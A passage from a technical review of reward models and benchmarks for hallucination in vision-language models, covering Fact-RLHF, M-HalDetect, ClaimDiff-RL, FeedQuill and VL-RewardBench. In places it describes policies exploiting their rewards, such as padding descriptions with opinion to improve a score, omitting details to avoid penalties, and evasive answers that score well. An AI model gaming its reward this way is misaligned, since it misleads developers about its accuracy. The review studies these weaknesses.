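Here $q_j$ is the probability that sentence $j$ contains a hallucination. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

In early experiments, the two-class version penalised hallucinations as intended but gave very good scores to analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that harmless analysis is much easier to recognise than a correct factual claim. The classifier has to find two dogs in the image to confirm that they are there, but it can recognise a sentence about a lively atmosphere from its wording.

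Because the score is an average over sentences, adding opinion to a description can improve it. Three sentences with hallucination probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.30. Adding a closing remark about the atmosphere, with a probability of 0.01, improves the score to 0.23, although the doubtful claim is still there. Selecting descriptions by this score therefore favours those with more opinion and fewer facts. Gunjal and colleagues found that the problem was smaller when analysis had its own class, and they used the three-class version to select answers.

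Training InstructBLIP directly on the labelled segments with a variant of DPO reduced hallucination by 41 percent when analysis was left out of the training. Treating analysis as bad gave no improvement, possibly because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely may have led the model to keep describing after it had run out of accurate things to mention.

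### Selecting descriptions with the classifier

For the main test, people marked up descriptions of 50 new images. The hallucination rate is the share of words that are in inaccurate segments. The count excludes analysis, so adding opinion to a description cannot lower the rate. The baseline in each case is the single description the model writes at temperature zero.

| Model writing the descriptions | Candidates | Truthful, baseline | Truthful, selected | Fall in hallucination |
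|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 71% | 87% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 16 | 71% | 82% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 16 | 80.5% | 83.4% | 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 16 | 47.6% | 70.7% | 44% |

The abstract gives 57 percent for mPLUG-Owl, another open model, but the human ratings in the paper imply 44 percent. Either way, a classifier trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions was useful for a different model. The evidence that it helped LLaVA is much weaker, because a gain of three points on 50 images could easily be chance.

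A further problem with LLaVA is that the classifier seems to score its errors or its style too favorably. The selected LLaVA descriptions had an average score of 0.16, better than the 0.26 of InstructBLIP's best-of-64 descriptions, but people found them less truthful (83.4 percent compared with 87 percent). Scores and human ratings still agreed well across all the systems in the test.

Gunjal and colleagues consider best-of-64 selection too slow for practical use. They also noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic. This is a predictable side effect of labels that penalise false details but give no credit for true ones.

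### A 2026 reward model tested on the same data

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, trained a reward model without human labels. They had a vision-language model describe clean and noisy images, sometimes with a prompt that encouraged speculation, and cut the descriptions into phrases. The same model judged whether each phrase matched the clean image. They then trained a much smaller model, based on CLIP, on these judgements. Its score is the similarity between its representations of the image and the phrase.

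One part of their loss has the Bradley-Terry form. It raises the similarity of a supported phrase above that of a hallucinated phrase for the same image, and it gives more weight to pairs where the vision-language model's judgements had high confidence.

On M-HalDetect, this reward model reached an accuracy of 72.0 percent and an F1 score of 81.7, compared with 68.9 and 78.7 for the version of CLIP it started from. The two-class classifier from 2024 scored higher, with 79.2 percent accuracy on sentences, but it was trained on thousands of human-labelled descriptions from the same dataset. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of positive examples in a test set, and the values published in 2026 imply 82 percent for the new model and 75 percent for the original CLIP. A single test set cannot have both shares, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

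Because the model is small, it can score each phrase while the policy is still writing, and the policy retries any phrase that scores low. On the AMBER benchmark, this reduced the share of objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned that were not in the image from 7.8 to 3.9 percent. It also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the image, 48.2 percent instead of 51.0 percent.

### Scoring several answers in one pass

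An ordinary reward model processes the image again for every candidate answer. Yang and colleagues put the image, the question and all the candidates into one sequence, with a special token between answers, and read a score from the last token of each. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

With two answers, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a constant to all the scores still changes nothing.

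An answer's score can now depend on the other candidates. The hidden states of later answers can reflect earlier ones, so if two answers disagree about the number of dogs, the model can use that disagreement when scoring the later one. The first answer's score can't reflect the others, because they come later in the sequence. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to discourage a preference for any position.

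When trained on the same 73,000 examples, Molmo2-4B averaged 54.0 percent accuracy over six benchmarks with separate scoring and 64.8 percent with joint scoring. Qwen3-VL-4B, another open model of that size, improved only from 63.0 to 65.1 percent, and it did better with separate scoring on all three benchmarks of image pairs. Molmo2-4B's large gain may therefore be due in large part to its poor performance with separate scoring.

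The speed advantage is more dependable. Scoring four answers took about half as long for images and about a quarter as long for video, where the visual input makes up most of the sequence. Yang and colleagues did not test accuracy with more than four answers.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Chen and colleagues divide the score into 21 dimensions, including object counting, object location and harmful content. From the hidden state at the end of the question, their model predicts which three dimensions matter most and how much weight $\alpha_k$ each should get. It then reads a score $s_k$ for each dimension from the end of the answer and combines them:

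$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k \in \text{top 3}} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

A developer can then see whether an answer lost points for its counting or for its reasoning.

The model also uses a different loss. For a pair with a clear preference, the loss is $\max(0,\, 0.3 - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This loss is zero once $\Delta$ reaches 0.3, so training does not keep widening the gap on easy pairs. For a tie, the loss is $\Delta^2$, which pulls the scores together. The usual Bradley-Terry loss cannot handle ties, but with this replacement $\Delta$ no longer corresponds to a probability of being preferred.

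Three AI judges chose the relevant dimensions and compared the answers on them. Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs where all three judges agreed with the original overall label, about 321,000 out of 414,000. This filter removes many labelling errors, but it also removes pairs where a human annotator noticed something that an AI judge missed. Those pairs are the most useful ones for training a reward model for factual accuracy.

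None of the 21 dimensions is specifically for hallucination, so a false claim has to be scored under counting, location or some other dimension. On the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, the model scored 75.2 percent, while Skywork-VL-Reward, which outputs a single number, scored 79.8 percent. Both scored 73 percent overall. The separate scores make the result easier to inspect, but these results give no evidence that they improve hallucination detection.

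### Judges that write a verdict

Generative reward models keep the word-prediction layer, so they can write a critique or a chain of reasoning before their verdict. Unlike a single number, this gives people an explanation they can read. However, these models are slower because they write their verdicts one token at a time, and comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 verdicts. The order of the answers can also influence the result.

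Writing out the reasoning may be particularly useful for judging factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues list results for UnifiedReward, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters, and for a version that reasons before giving its verdict. On the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, the reasoning version scored 72.5 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for the original. In the other two categories, the scores differed by about one point or less. The two versions may also differ in their training, but it makes sense that checking an answer claim by claim would help most where one false detail decides the comparison.

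Results for judges of this kind depend heavily on how researchers run them. Chen and colleagues report an average of 36.9 percent on VL-RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that either team could prompt for a verdict, while Yang and colleagues report 66.7 percent. The difference presumably comes from the prompt or from how each team extracted the verdict, and it is larger than most differences between reward models that these benchmarks are meant to measure.

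## Giving the reward model captions and answer keys

A reward model that starts from the same supervised model as the policy can miss the same false claims. Earlier work on text models dealt with weak reward models by repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues thought this would be too expensive, and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at judging images. Their images already had human-written captions and answers, so Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF) adds this text to the reward model's input. It also adds a few fixed rules to the reward model's score.

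### What the reward model reads

Besides the image $I$, the question $x$ and the answer $y$, the augmented reward model receives a block of text $F$, headed "Factual Information", between the image and the question:

$$r_\theta(I, x, y) \quad\longrightarrow\quad r_\theta(I, F, x, y)$$

For most questions, $F$ consists of the five captions that people wrote for the image in COCO. For multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset of image questions that often need outside knowledge, $F$ consists of three rationales that people wrote to justify the correct answer.

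Sun and colleagues trained the augmented reward model on the same labeled comparisons as the ordinary one, so the captions do not change which answer counts as better. The reward model receives the facts both during training and when it scores the policy's answers. If they appeared only at the scoring stage, it would never have learned to use them. The policy never receives them, so people can use the finished model on images that have no captions. Best-of-N selection would need the facts for users' own images, because the reward model has to score answers about those images.

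Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a restaurant. The policy replies that the sign is not very clear and guesses that the place sells American fast food. The caption gives the name as Javier's Tacos and describes the food as Mexican, so the answer gets a reward of 0.0. Without the caption, the reward model would have to read the unclear sign itself to catch the error.

Both answers in a training pair come with the same captions, so anything the captions add equally to both scores cancels out of the reward gap. The captions therefore affect training only through how well each answer matches them. Judging that match means comparing text with text, which a language model probably does better than comparing text with image features. The drawback is that once the captions produce a large gap in favour of the right answer, the pair does little to improve the model's use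 of the image.

All the human comparisons came from LLaVA's conversations and none from A-OKVQA, so the reward model seems to have trained with captions alone and then been given rationales, which it had not seen in training. That may still work, since captions and rationales are both short sentences about the image, but Sun and colleagues do not test it.

### Points for correct answers and for length

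The rest of Fact-RLHF is arithmetic on the answer. If $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and 896 is the maximum, the total reward before the Kullback-Leibler penalty is

$$R = r_\theta(I,F,x,y) + 2\,[\text{correct}] - 8\,[\text{incomplete}] + k\,\frac{n}{896}$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first bracket applies only to questions with an answer key: 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes-or-no questions, out of some 72,000. The coefficient $k$ depends on the type of question.

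| Type of question | $k$ | Effect of 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.1 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.3 |

On a general question, it takes about 179 extra tokens to cancel the 2 points for a correct answer ($2 \times 896/10$), which leaves plenty of room for an explanation.

A description loses 2 points for 45 extra tokens. Descriptions have no answer key, so the learned score has to offset this penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 2 means an 88 percent chance of being preferred, so a description that is 45 tokens longer than another gets the higher total only if the reward model gives it at least an 88 percent chance of being better. At 100 extra tokens, it needs a 99 percent chance. Few pairs are that clear, so the length rule probably decides many comparisons between descriptions of different lengths, whatever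 the captions contain.

The 8-point deduction stops the policy from ending responses mid-sentence to avoid the length penalty. For a description, the deduction equals the length penalty for 179 tokens.

Sun and colleagues penalise length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. It is less clear how a bonus for longer answers to reasoning questions would improve accuracy, but it may have helped on LLaVA-Bench, the helpfulness test in which GPT-4 rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. Between supervised training and Fact-RLHF, the 7-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 95.0 to 109.5 on reasoning questions, but only from 88.8 to 93.0 on conversation and from 74.6 to 79.0 on detailed descriptions.

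### How MMHal-Bench scores an answer

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination on open-ended questions. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve kinds of object. The types include counting, spatial relations, and questions about absent objects, such as whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam. The questions are new, but the images come from the validation and test sets of the public Open Images dataset. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so that model's low score partly reflects this selection.

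The judge is a text-only GPT-4. It reads the names of object categories in the image, the question, an answer written by a person, and the answer under test. It rates answers without hallucinations from 3 to 6, depending on how informative they are, and answers with hallucinations from 0 to 2. GPT-4 and human judges agreed 94 percent of the time on whether answers from two models contained a hallucination.

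This scale makes the average hard to interpret. A false answer can move from 0 to 2 by becoming more informative, which raises the average without reducing the number of hallucinations. A truthful but useless answer gets 3, and no model that Sun and colleagues tested averaged more than 2.53. A model that always said it could not tell should therefore outscore all of them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that evasive answers can score well and recommend using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench.

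The judge also depends on text that does not cover everything in the picture. One worked example in its instructions concerns a photograph of a dog under an umbrella on a beach. The tested answer places the dog near the water, and the explanation calls this false because the image contains no water. But neither the human-written answer nor the category names mention water, so a judge with only that text could not have known this. The instructions warn GPT-4 that the human answer may be incomplete, but this example could teach it to treat an unmentioned detail as false.

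### Results with and without the facts

The main comparison uses a policy with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 13 billion.

| Training of the policy | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Fact-RLHF did better than ordinary RLHF on MMHal-Bench and kept the gain in helpfulness. It also recovered most of the multiple-choice accuracy on MMBench that ordinary RLHF had lost. The bonus for correct answers may explain that recovery, because it trains the policy directly on multiple-choice questions.

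The F1 score on POPE is lower because the model answers "yes" less often. Half the objects that POPE asks about are in the image, but the share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1 percent after supervised training to 41.8 percent after Fact-RLHF. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on questions about randomly chosen objects. It rose by about half a point on questions about common objects and about objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, where the model is most likely to guess from context.

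We can't tell from this comparison whether the captions helped, because Fact-RLHF adds the captions, the correctness bonus and the length and completeness rules all at once. Sun and colleagues blame the failure of ordinary RLHF on longer answers, which a length penalty might have fixed without captions. Two more runs, one with only the captions and one with only the rules, would have separated the effects. Sun and colleagues could also have used less compute by comparing the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs with and without captions, but they give only one figure, 65 percent for their final reward model.

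The improvement from 1.8 to 2.1 is also small for MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 1.3 on it in the ablation table and 1.55 in the appendix, a difference almost as large as the improvement. Both scores appear to be for the same model, since the results on the other three benchmarks match.

The appendix also gives the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that the judge found to contain a hallucination.

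| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| Supervised, 7B | 1.76 | 67% |
| Fact-RLHF, 7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 84% |
| Supervised, 13B | 2.43 | 55% |
| Fact-RLHF, 13B | 2.53 | 57% |

Fact-RLHF did not reduce the hallucination rate at either size. The rate rose by only one or two answers out of 96, which is too few to show that Fact-RLHF made hallucination worse. Since the number of answers with hallucinations hardly changed, the higher scores must come mostly from answers that the judge found more informative. At 13 billion parameters, nearly all the improvement over LLaVA came from better supervised data. The appendix has no rate for ordinary RLHF, which might have been higher than both.

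The results for each question type are too noisy to add much, because each type has only 12 questions. On questions about absent objects, for example, Fact-RLHF lowered the average score from 2.08 to 1.83 at 7 billion parameters but raised it from 1.75 to 2.67 at 13 billion.

Three human evaluators, who did not know which model wrote which answer, preferred Fact-RLHF's answers to the supervised model's 35 times to 20 with 41 ties at the smaller model size, and 49 to 11 with 36 ties at the larger. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the answers, but it does not isolate the effect of the captions or measure hallucination separately.

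### What captions leave out

A COCO caption is usually one sentence about the main things in a picture, and five captions of the same picture tend to repeat each other. They can show that a response invented a rider on a parked motorcycle, but many errors are about details that captions rarely mention. For example, one MMHal-Bench photograph shows five oysters, and LLaVA counted three. A caption such as "a plate of oysters" would fit both numbers, so the reward model would still have to count the oysters in the image.

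The reward model can also learn to penalize every detail missing from the captions, including true ones, if such details are often false in the training pairs. A policy trained against it would then describe the main objects and little else. Sun and colleagues did not test for this, but they could have compared the reward model's scores for true and false details that the captions omit.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, give a simple model of how many errors a reference caption can catch. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts and the reference caption covers $m$ of them. An answer gets $e$ facts wrong, and an error comes to light only if it concerns a fact in the reference. If both the errors and the reference facts fall at random, the chance that every error escapes is

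$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If there are 50 facts and the reference covers 10 of them, a single error goes undetected 80 percent of the time, and three errors all go undetected 50 percent of the time. If the reference covers 25 facts, these figures fall to 50 and 12 percent. Real captions probably reveal fewer errors, because they mostly describe prominent objects, while models make many of their mistakes about small ones.

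Lu and colleagues conclude that a poorer reference slows training but does not change the best possible answer, which covers every fact and gets none wrong. This holds only if every fact has some chance of appearing in a reference. If reference captions never mention the writing on signs, an answer can misread every sign without penalty, however long training goes on.

The gaps in captions may also explain why filtering LLaVA's training data with the augmented reward model hardly helped. GPT-4 wrote that data from captions and object lists, so its mistakes were mostly added details that the captions could not contradict. A reward model relying on similar captions would have had little chance of finding them.

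### Facts for images that nobody has annotated

Most images have no human-written captions. An object detector could list the objects in any image and their positions, but only for the categories it was trained on, and the reward model would receive its mistakes as facts. A vision-language model can write a much fuller description but may hallucinate parts of it.

Lu and colleagues use generated captions as references and an existing vision-language model, without further training, as the reward model. The model compares the policy's caption with the reference, lists possible omissions and disagreements, and checks each one against the image. It counts an omission only if the missing fact appears in the image, and a disagreement only if the image contradicts the policy's caption. It then gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and writing quality, and a weighted combination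 of these is the reward.

This reward is fact-aware only in the sense of having facts in its input, because no human comparisons go into it.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, in this way. Its factuality score on CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions, rose from 76.3 to 81.5. They then had the trained model write new references and repeated the training from the original starting point. The resulting model scored 86.4, compared with 82.0 for GPT-5.4. Coverage rose from 71.3 to 74.2, so the gain in accuracy did not come from leaving things out.

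The results on other measures are less clear. On DecapBench, another caption benchmark, precision fell from 87.8 after the first round to 86.4 after the second. On the video benchmark VCapsBench, accuracy and coverage improved, but the rate of inconsistencies rose from 11.8 to 13.7 percent. The reward matched human preferences between models' captions 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Human raters still ranked the trained model first for factual correctness on 500 new images, so even a fairly unreliable reward can be useful when training averages it over many captions.

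### The same judge with and without a reference

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes the kind of comparison missing for LLaVA-RLHF. The policy is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with supervised training on long captions. In two of the runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview receives the image and gives each new caption a single score out of 10. These runs differ only in whether Gemini also receives a reference caption, which it generated itself.

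Two other runs use the reference to break the score into parts. Gemini lists $D$ differences between the policy's caption and the reference, checks each against the image, and records which caption is wrong and how badly. A true detail that the reference omits costs nothing. If $E$ is the sum of the policy's errors weighted by severity, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight, the simpler version of the reward is

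$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{w_{\max} D}$$

The weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If two of five differences are errors, one minor and one severe, $E$ is 2.6 and the reward is 0.675. The other version compares the policy's errors with the reference's, so the policy can also gain by being right where the reference is wrong.

The table gives F1 scores on CAPability, a public benchmark of detailed captions.

| Reward | Counting | Reading text | Average of nine skills |
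|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start) | 44.1 | 95.4 | 69.5 |
| Single score, no reference | 31.1 | 91.5 | 65.8 |
| Single score, with reference | 37.0 | 93.8 | 67.9 |
| Differences, policy's errors only | 45.6 | 93.0 | 69.3 |
| Differences, compared with reference | 49.8 | 95.4 | 71.5 |

Adding a reference to the single-score judge raised the average by 2.1 points, but the policy still ended up worse than before training. It had learned to avoid false claims by writing shorter captions that left things out, and it did this more without the reference. Comparing the captions difference by difference helped more than adding the reference to the input. This suggests that captions can help LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, but that a single score for a whole answer may waste much of the information in them.

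A second test measured how many errors Gemini finds in the same captions with and without a human-written reference. On 160 images, it found an average of 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the reference and 0.97 with only the image. It also found more omissions with the reference, 0.80 per caption compared with 0.44. Some of the additional errors could be false alarms, but three human experts checked about 300 of the labels Gemini made with a reference and agreed with 87 percent of them. If that figure holds for the hallucinations, about 0.2 of the 1.52 would be false alarms, too few to explain the whole difference. So even a strong judge that can see the image seems to overlook errors unless it also has text showing where to look.

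Agreement between judges was weaker. When GPT-5.2 judged the same captions, the rank correlation between its counts and Gemini's was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions. Gemini also wrote the training references, gave the rewards and judged the 160-image test, so any blind spot it has would affect all three. This makes the results on CAPability more convincing.

Developers still have to choose how cautious the policy should be. With equal weights for all errors, the policy averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 omissions per caption. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, it averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 omissions.

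*ClaimDiff-RL* also reduces the reward when a caption contains too many phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". The aim is to stop the policy from hedging everything, but the rule counts phrases without checking whether the image is unclear. The rule could therefore discourage some of the honest uncertainty that comparisons of factual accuracy are meant to encourage.

### Checking claims one at a time

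Other methods split the answer into short claims instead of looking for differences from a reference. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes one such method, FeedQuill, in which a language model divides a caption into statements of at most 12 words, each with one subject and one predicate. A vision-language model then marks each statement true or false from the image alone. The reward is an F1 score, where precision is the share of statements that are true and recall is the share of the image's content that the caption covers. If 8 of 10 statements are true and recall is 50 percent, the reward is 0.62. The score penalizes long captions with many guesses for low precision and vague captions for low recall, even when the vague ones contain no errors.

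Measuring recall requires a list of what the caption should have included, whereas precision can be measured from the image alone. *BalCapRL* (2026) gets this list by also splitting a reference caption into statements, and a language model checks how many of them the policy's caption mentions or implies. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for video, using a list of claims from Gemini. It checks the policy's claims against the video and matches them one to one with the listed claims, so restating a fact earns no extra credit.

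These methods check every claim separately, including claims that a reference omits. But the checks are only as accurate as the model that makes them. A model that cannot tell three oysters from five will approve the wrong count, just as an ordinary reward model would. According to *RLAIF-V* (2025), FGAIF uses ChatGPT to split an answer into parts about objects, attributes or relations, and LLaVA-1.5-13B to give feedback on each part. *RLAIF-V* criticizes this method for relying on a proprietary model and covering only three kinds of error in image captions, which leaves out most of what people ask a vision-language model to do.

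Answer keys can also test a description indirectly. *Ground What You See* (2026) has the policy describe the image and gives a reward if a language model can answer the question correctly from the description alone. Because the language model cannot see the image, the description has to contain the relevant facts. However, a false claim unrelated to the question does not lower the reward, so the reward is a weak measure of the accuracy of the rest of the description. CapRL, an earlier captioning model trained with a similar reward, scored 63.8 for factuality in the CapMAS tests by Lu and colleagues, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B before Lu and colleagues trained it. CapRL may have started from a weaker model, so the reward did not necessarily cause its lower score.

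## Accuracy on unseen images and new datasets

Test pairs can be new to a reward model in three ways, and "unseen images" may refer to any of them. Sometimes only the images are new, and the questions, the models that wrote the answers and the labelling method are the same as in training. Sometimes another team built the pairs by a different method, such as inserting errors into good answers instead of ranking answers as they stand. Sometimes the answers come from a policy whose answers the reward model has never scored. The third case is normal in practice, because a policy's answers change as it trains and developers keep replacing policies with newer ones.

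A new dataset usually involves all of these changes at once, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy which one caused it. M-HalDetect comes closer to isolating a change of policy. Its classifier learned only from InstructBLIP's descriptions, but it could still select the more truthful descriptions from those mPLUG-Owl wrote.

### Three training sets and nine tests

Li, Wen and colleagues trained three reward models from InternVL2-8B with nearly the same settings: one on VLFeedback's AI rankings, one on POVID's inserted errors and one on RLHF-V's human corrections. They held out 1,000 questions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other two for testing, with no images shared between the training and test sets. The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of every model on every dataset, giving three in-distribution and six out-of-distribution results.

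| Training data | Test on VLFeedback | Test on POVID | Test on RLHF-V | Average on the two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 71.3 |

In-distribution accuracy averages 91.4 percent, so new images alone cause few errors. Out-of-distribution accuracy averages 68.1 percent, but the six results in that average range from 47.8 to 89.5 percent.

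The POVID model is the extreme case. A developer who tested it only on held-out POVID pairs would conclude that it was perfect, yet on RLHF-V it does no better than a coin. (Its 47.8 percent is below one half, but random guessing on 400 pairs often gives a result that low.)

The model trained on VLFeedback did slightly better on POVID than on its own test pairs, so a different dataset is not always harder. Both datasets take questions from LLaVA's training data, which may have helped, but this cannot fully explain the result because the model trained on POVID reached only 60 percent on VLFeedback. A more likely reason is that VLFeedback's answers come from many models and vary in many ways, so no single feature of writing style predicts the label as well as it does in POVID.

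RLHF-V was the hardest dataset for models trained on other data, and the best of these models reached 69 percent accuracy. Its paired answers are so alike that a general impression of quality is little help in choosing between them, which makes it the closest of the three datasets to a test of factual accuracy.

High in-distribution accuracy can also result from pairs that are easy to tell apart. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model had to compare two answers from the same model, and it matched only 65 percent of its validation labels.

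### More data, larger models and more image detail

VLFeedback is much larger than the other two datasets, which might explain why the model trained on it transfers best. Li, Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by training on random subsets.

| VLFeedback questions used | Test on VLFeedback | Test on POVID | Test on RLHF-V | Average on the two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 67.3 | 78.8 |
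| 5,000 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| 79,000 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

Using 26 times as many questions raised the out-of-distribution average by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance on tests of this size. Even the smallest subset transferred better than the full POVID or RLHF-V dataset.

The comparison between datasets is not quite fair, however. Each VLFeedback question has four answers, which can form six pairs, so 3,000 questions could supply 18,000 comparisons, more than three times as many as RLHF-V has. The comparison within VLFeedback avoids this problem and shows that more data of the same kind hardly helps, but it does not show how much mixing different kinds would help.

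Larger models did somewhat better. Li, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and the 8-billion-parameter version was the most accurate overall. But at every size, the model trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V.

They also varied the maximum number of sub-images into which the system divides each picture. More sub-images preserve more fine detail. In-distribution accuracy stayed about the same, while out-of-distribution accuracy generally rose slightly for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V but not for the one trained on VLFeedback. If the models were checking claims against the picture, one would expect the extra detail to help in distribution too. Reward models trained without any images also did nearly as well on the in-distribution tests.

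### How VL-RewardBench selects hard pairs

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models trained on different data. Among them, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has the most pairs about hallucination. Of its 1,250 pairs, 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general questions. The hallucination pairs come from the POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V datasets. In RLAIF-V, AI models judged how faithful the answers were. Annotators recorded the type of error for 895 pairs, and 59 percent of these involve an answer that mentions an object not in the image or denies one that is.

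To find difficult pairs, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small vision-language models judge each general and hallucination pair three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong by majority vote, and people then checked these and kept 932. For the reasoning pairs, they had commercial models answer questions from two tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10 percent. GPT-4o proposed the labels and people verified them.

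The mistakes of four models determined which pairs VL-RewardBench kept, so an accuracy of 70 percent on it does not mean that a judge gets 30 percent of ordinary comparisons wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of those four models, got only 19.1 percent of the hallucination pairs right, far below chance. On pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task, Gemini models scored above 95 percent.

Selection also weakens Li, Wei and colleagues' conclusion that judges have more trouble with perception than with reasoning. They base it on error rates, which were much higher on questions about whether an object is present (67.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini) than on reasoning questions (41.8 percent on average). But they selected the perception pairs, and not the reasoning pairs, for being hard for small models, so some of the difference must come from selection.

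Developers report both overall accuracy, which weights every pair equally, and a macro average, which weights the three subsets equally. Hallucination makes up 60 percent of overall accuracy but only a third of the macro average. A reward model that is good at catching false claims but poor at general questions will therefore score much higher on overall accuracy than on the macro average.

### Two broader benchmarks

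*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs with expert labels, covering general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. It has no hallucination category, so a false claim about an image can affect the score in several categories. The best models in the first tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both reached 72 percent.

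A single category can distort a scorer's overall result. Li, Fan and colleagues trained scorers of several sizes with the same method. On the safety pairs about bias, the 2-billion-parameter scorer scored 99.8 percent and the 8-billion-parameter one 18.7 percent. They attribute this to answer length, which raised the score in one model and lowered it in the other. The smaller scorer did better overall, 70.8 to 65.9 percent, although the larger one did better across five other categories, 65.8 to 60.2 percent.

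*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. Three involve generating or editing images. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, involves answering questions about images, and some of its answers contain sketches or edited pictures as well as text. In each reasoning pair, the preferred answer is correct, and three annotators agreed that its reasoning has no major errors. The rejected answer is either wrong or correct but based on faulty reasoning.

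The mixture of text and pictures is also a problem. GPT-5 chose correctly 88 percent of the time when only the better answer included an image, but 39 percent of the time when only the worse answer did. This benchmark is therefore a weak guide to how well a judge detects hallucinations in ordinary text answers.

### Current scores

Results on VL-RewardBench have improved a good deal since 2024. In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported a macro average of 70.0 percent for a trained 7-billion-parameter reward model, then the highest of any model. The table combines later results from three teams. Both Chen and colleagues and Li, Fan and colleagues give separate scores for hallucination, while Yang and colleagues give only the macro average.

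| Model | Type | Hallucination | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.6 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 70.7 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompted judge | – | – | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | – | – | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | – | – | 75.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | Trained | 65.3 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
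| Skywork-VL-Reward | Trained | 79.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B | Trained | 75.2 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues, 32B | Trained | 81.0 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, 4B | Trained | – | – | 82.2 |

The scorer that did best on hallucination has the lowest macro average of the trained models, because it got only 47.5 percent of the general questions right. Its lead over Skywork-VL-Reward on hallucination is too small to mean much with 749 pairs.

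Li, Fan and colleagues also show that two scorers can score almost the same on a broad benchmark and still differ at detecting hallucinations. They trained both on captions paired with altered copies. The CLIP image encoder could easily detect the alterations in one training set but mostly could not in the other. The scorers reached 59.7 and 60.3 percent on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0 and 78.4 percent on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. A developer who cares about factual accuracy should therefore look at the hallucination score itself.

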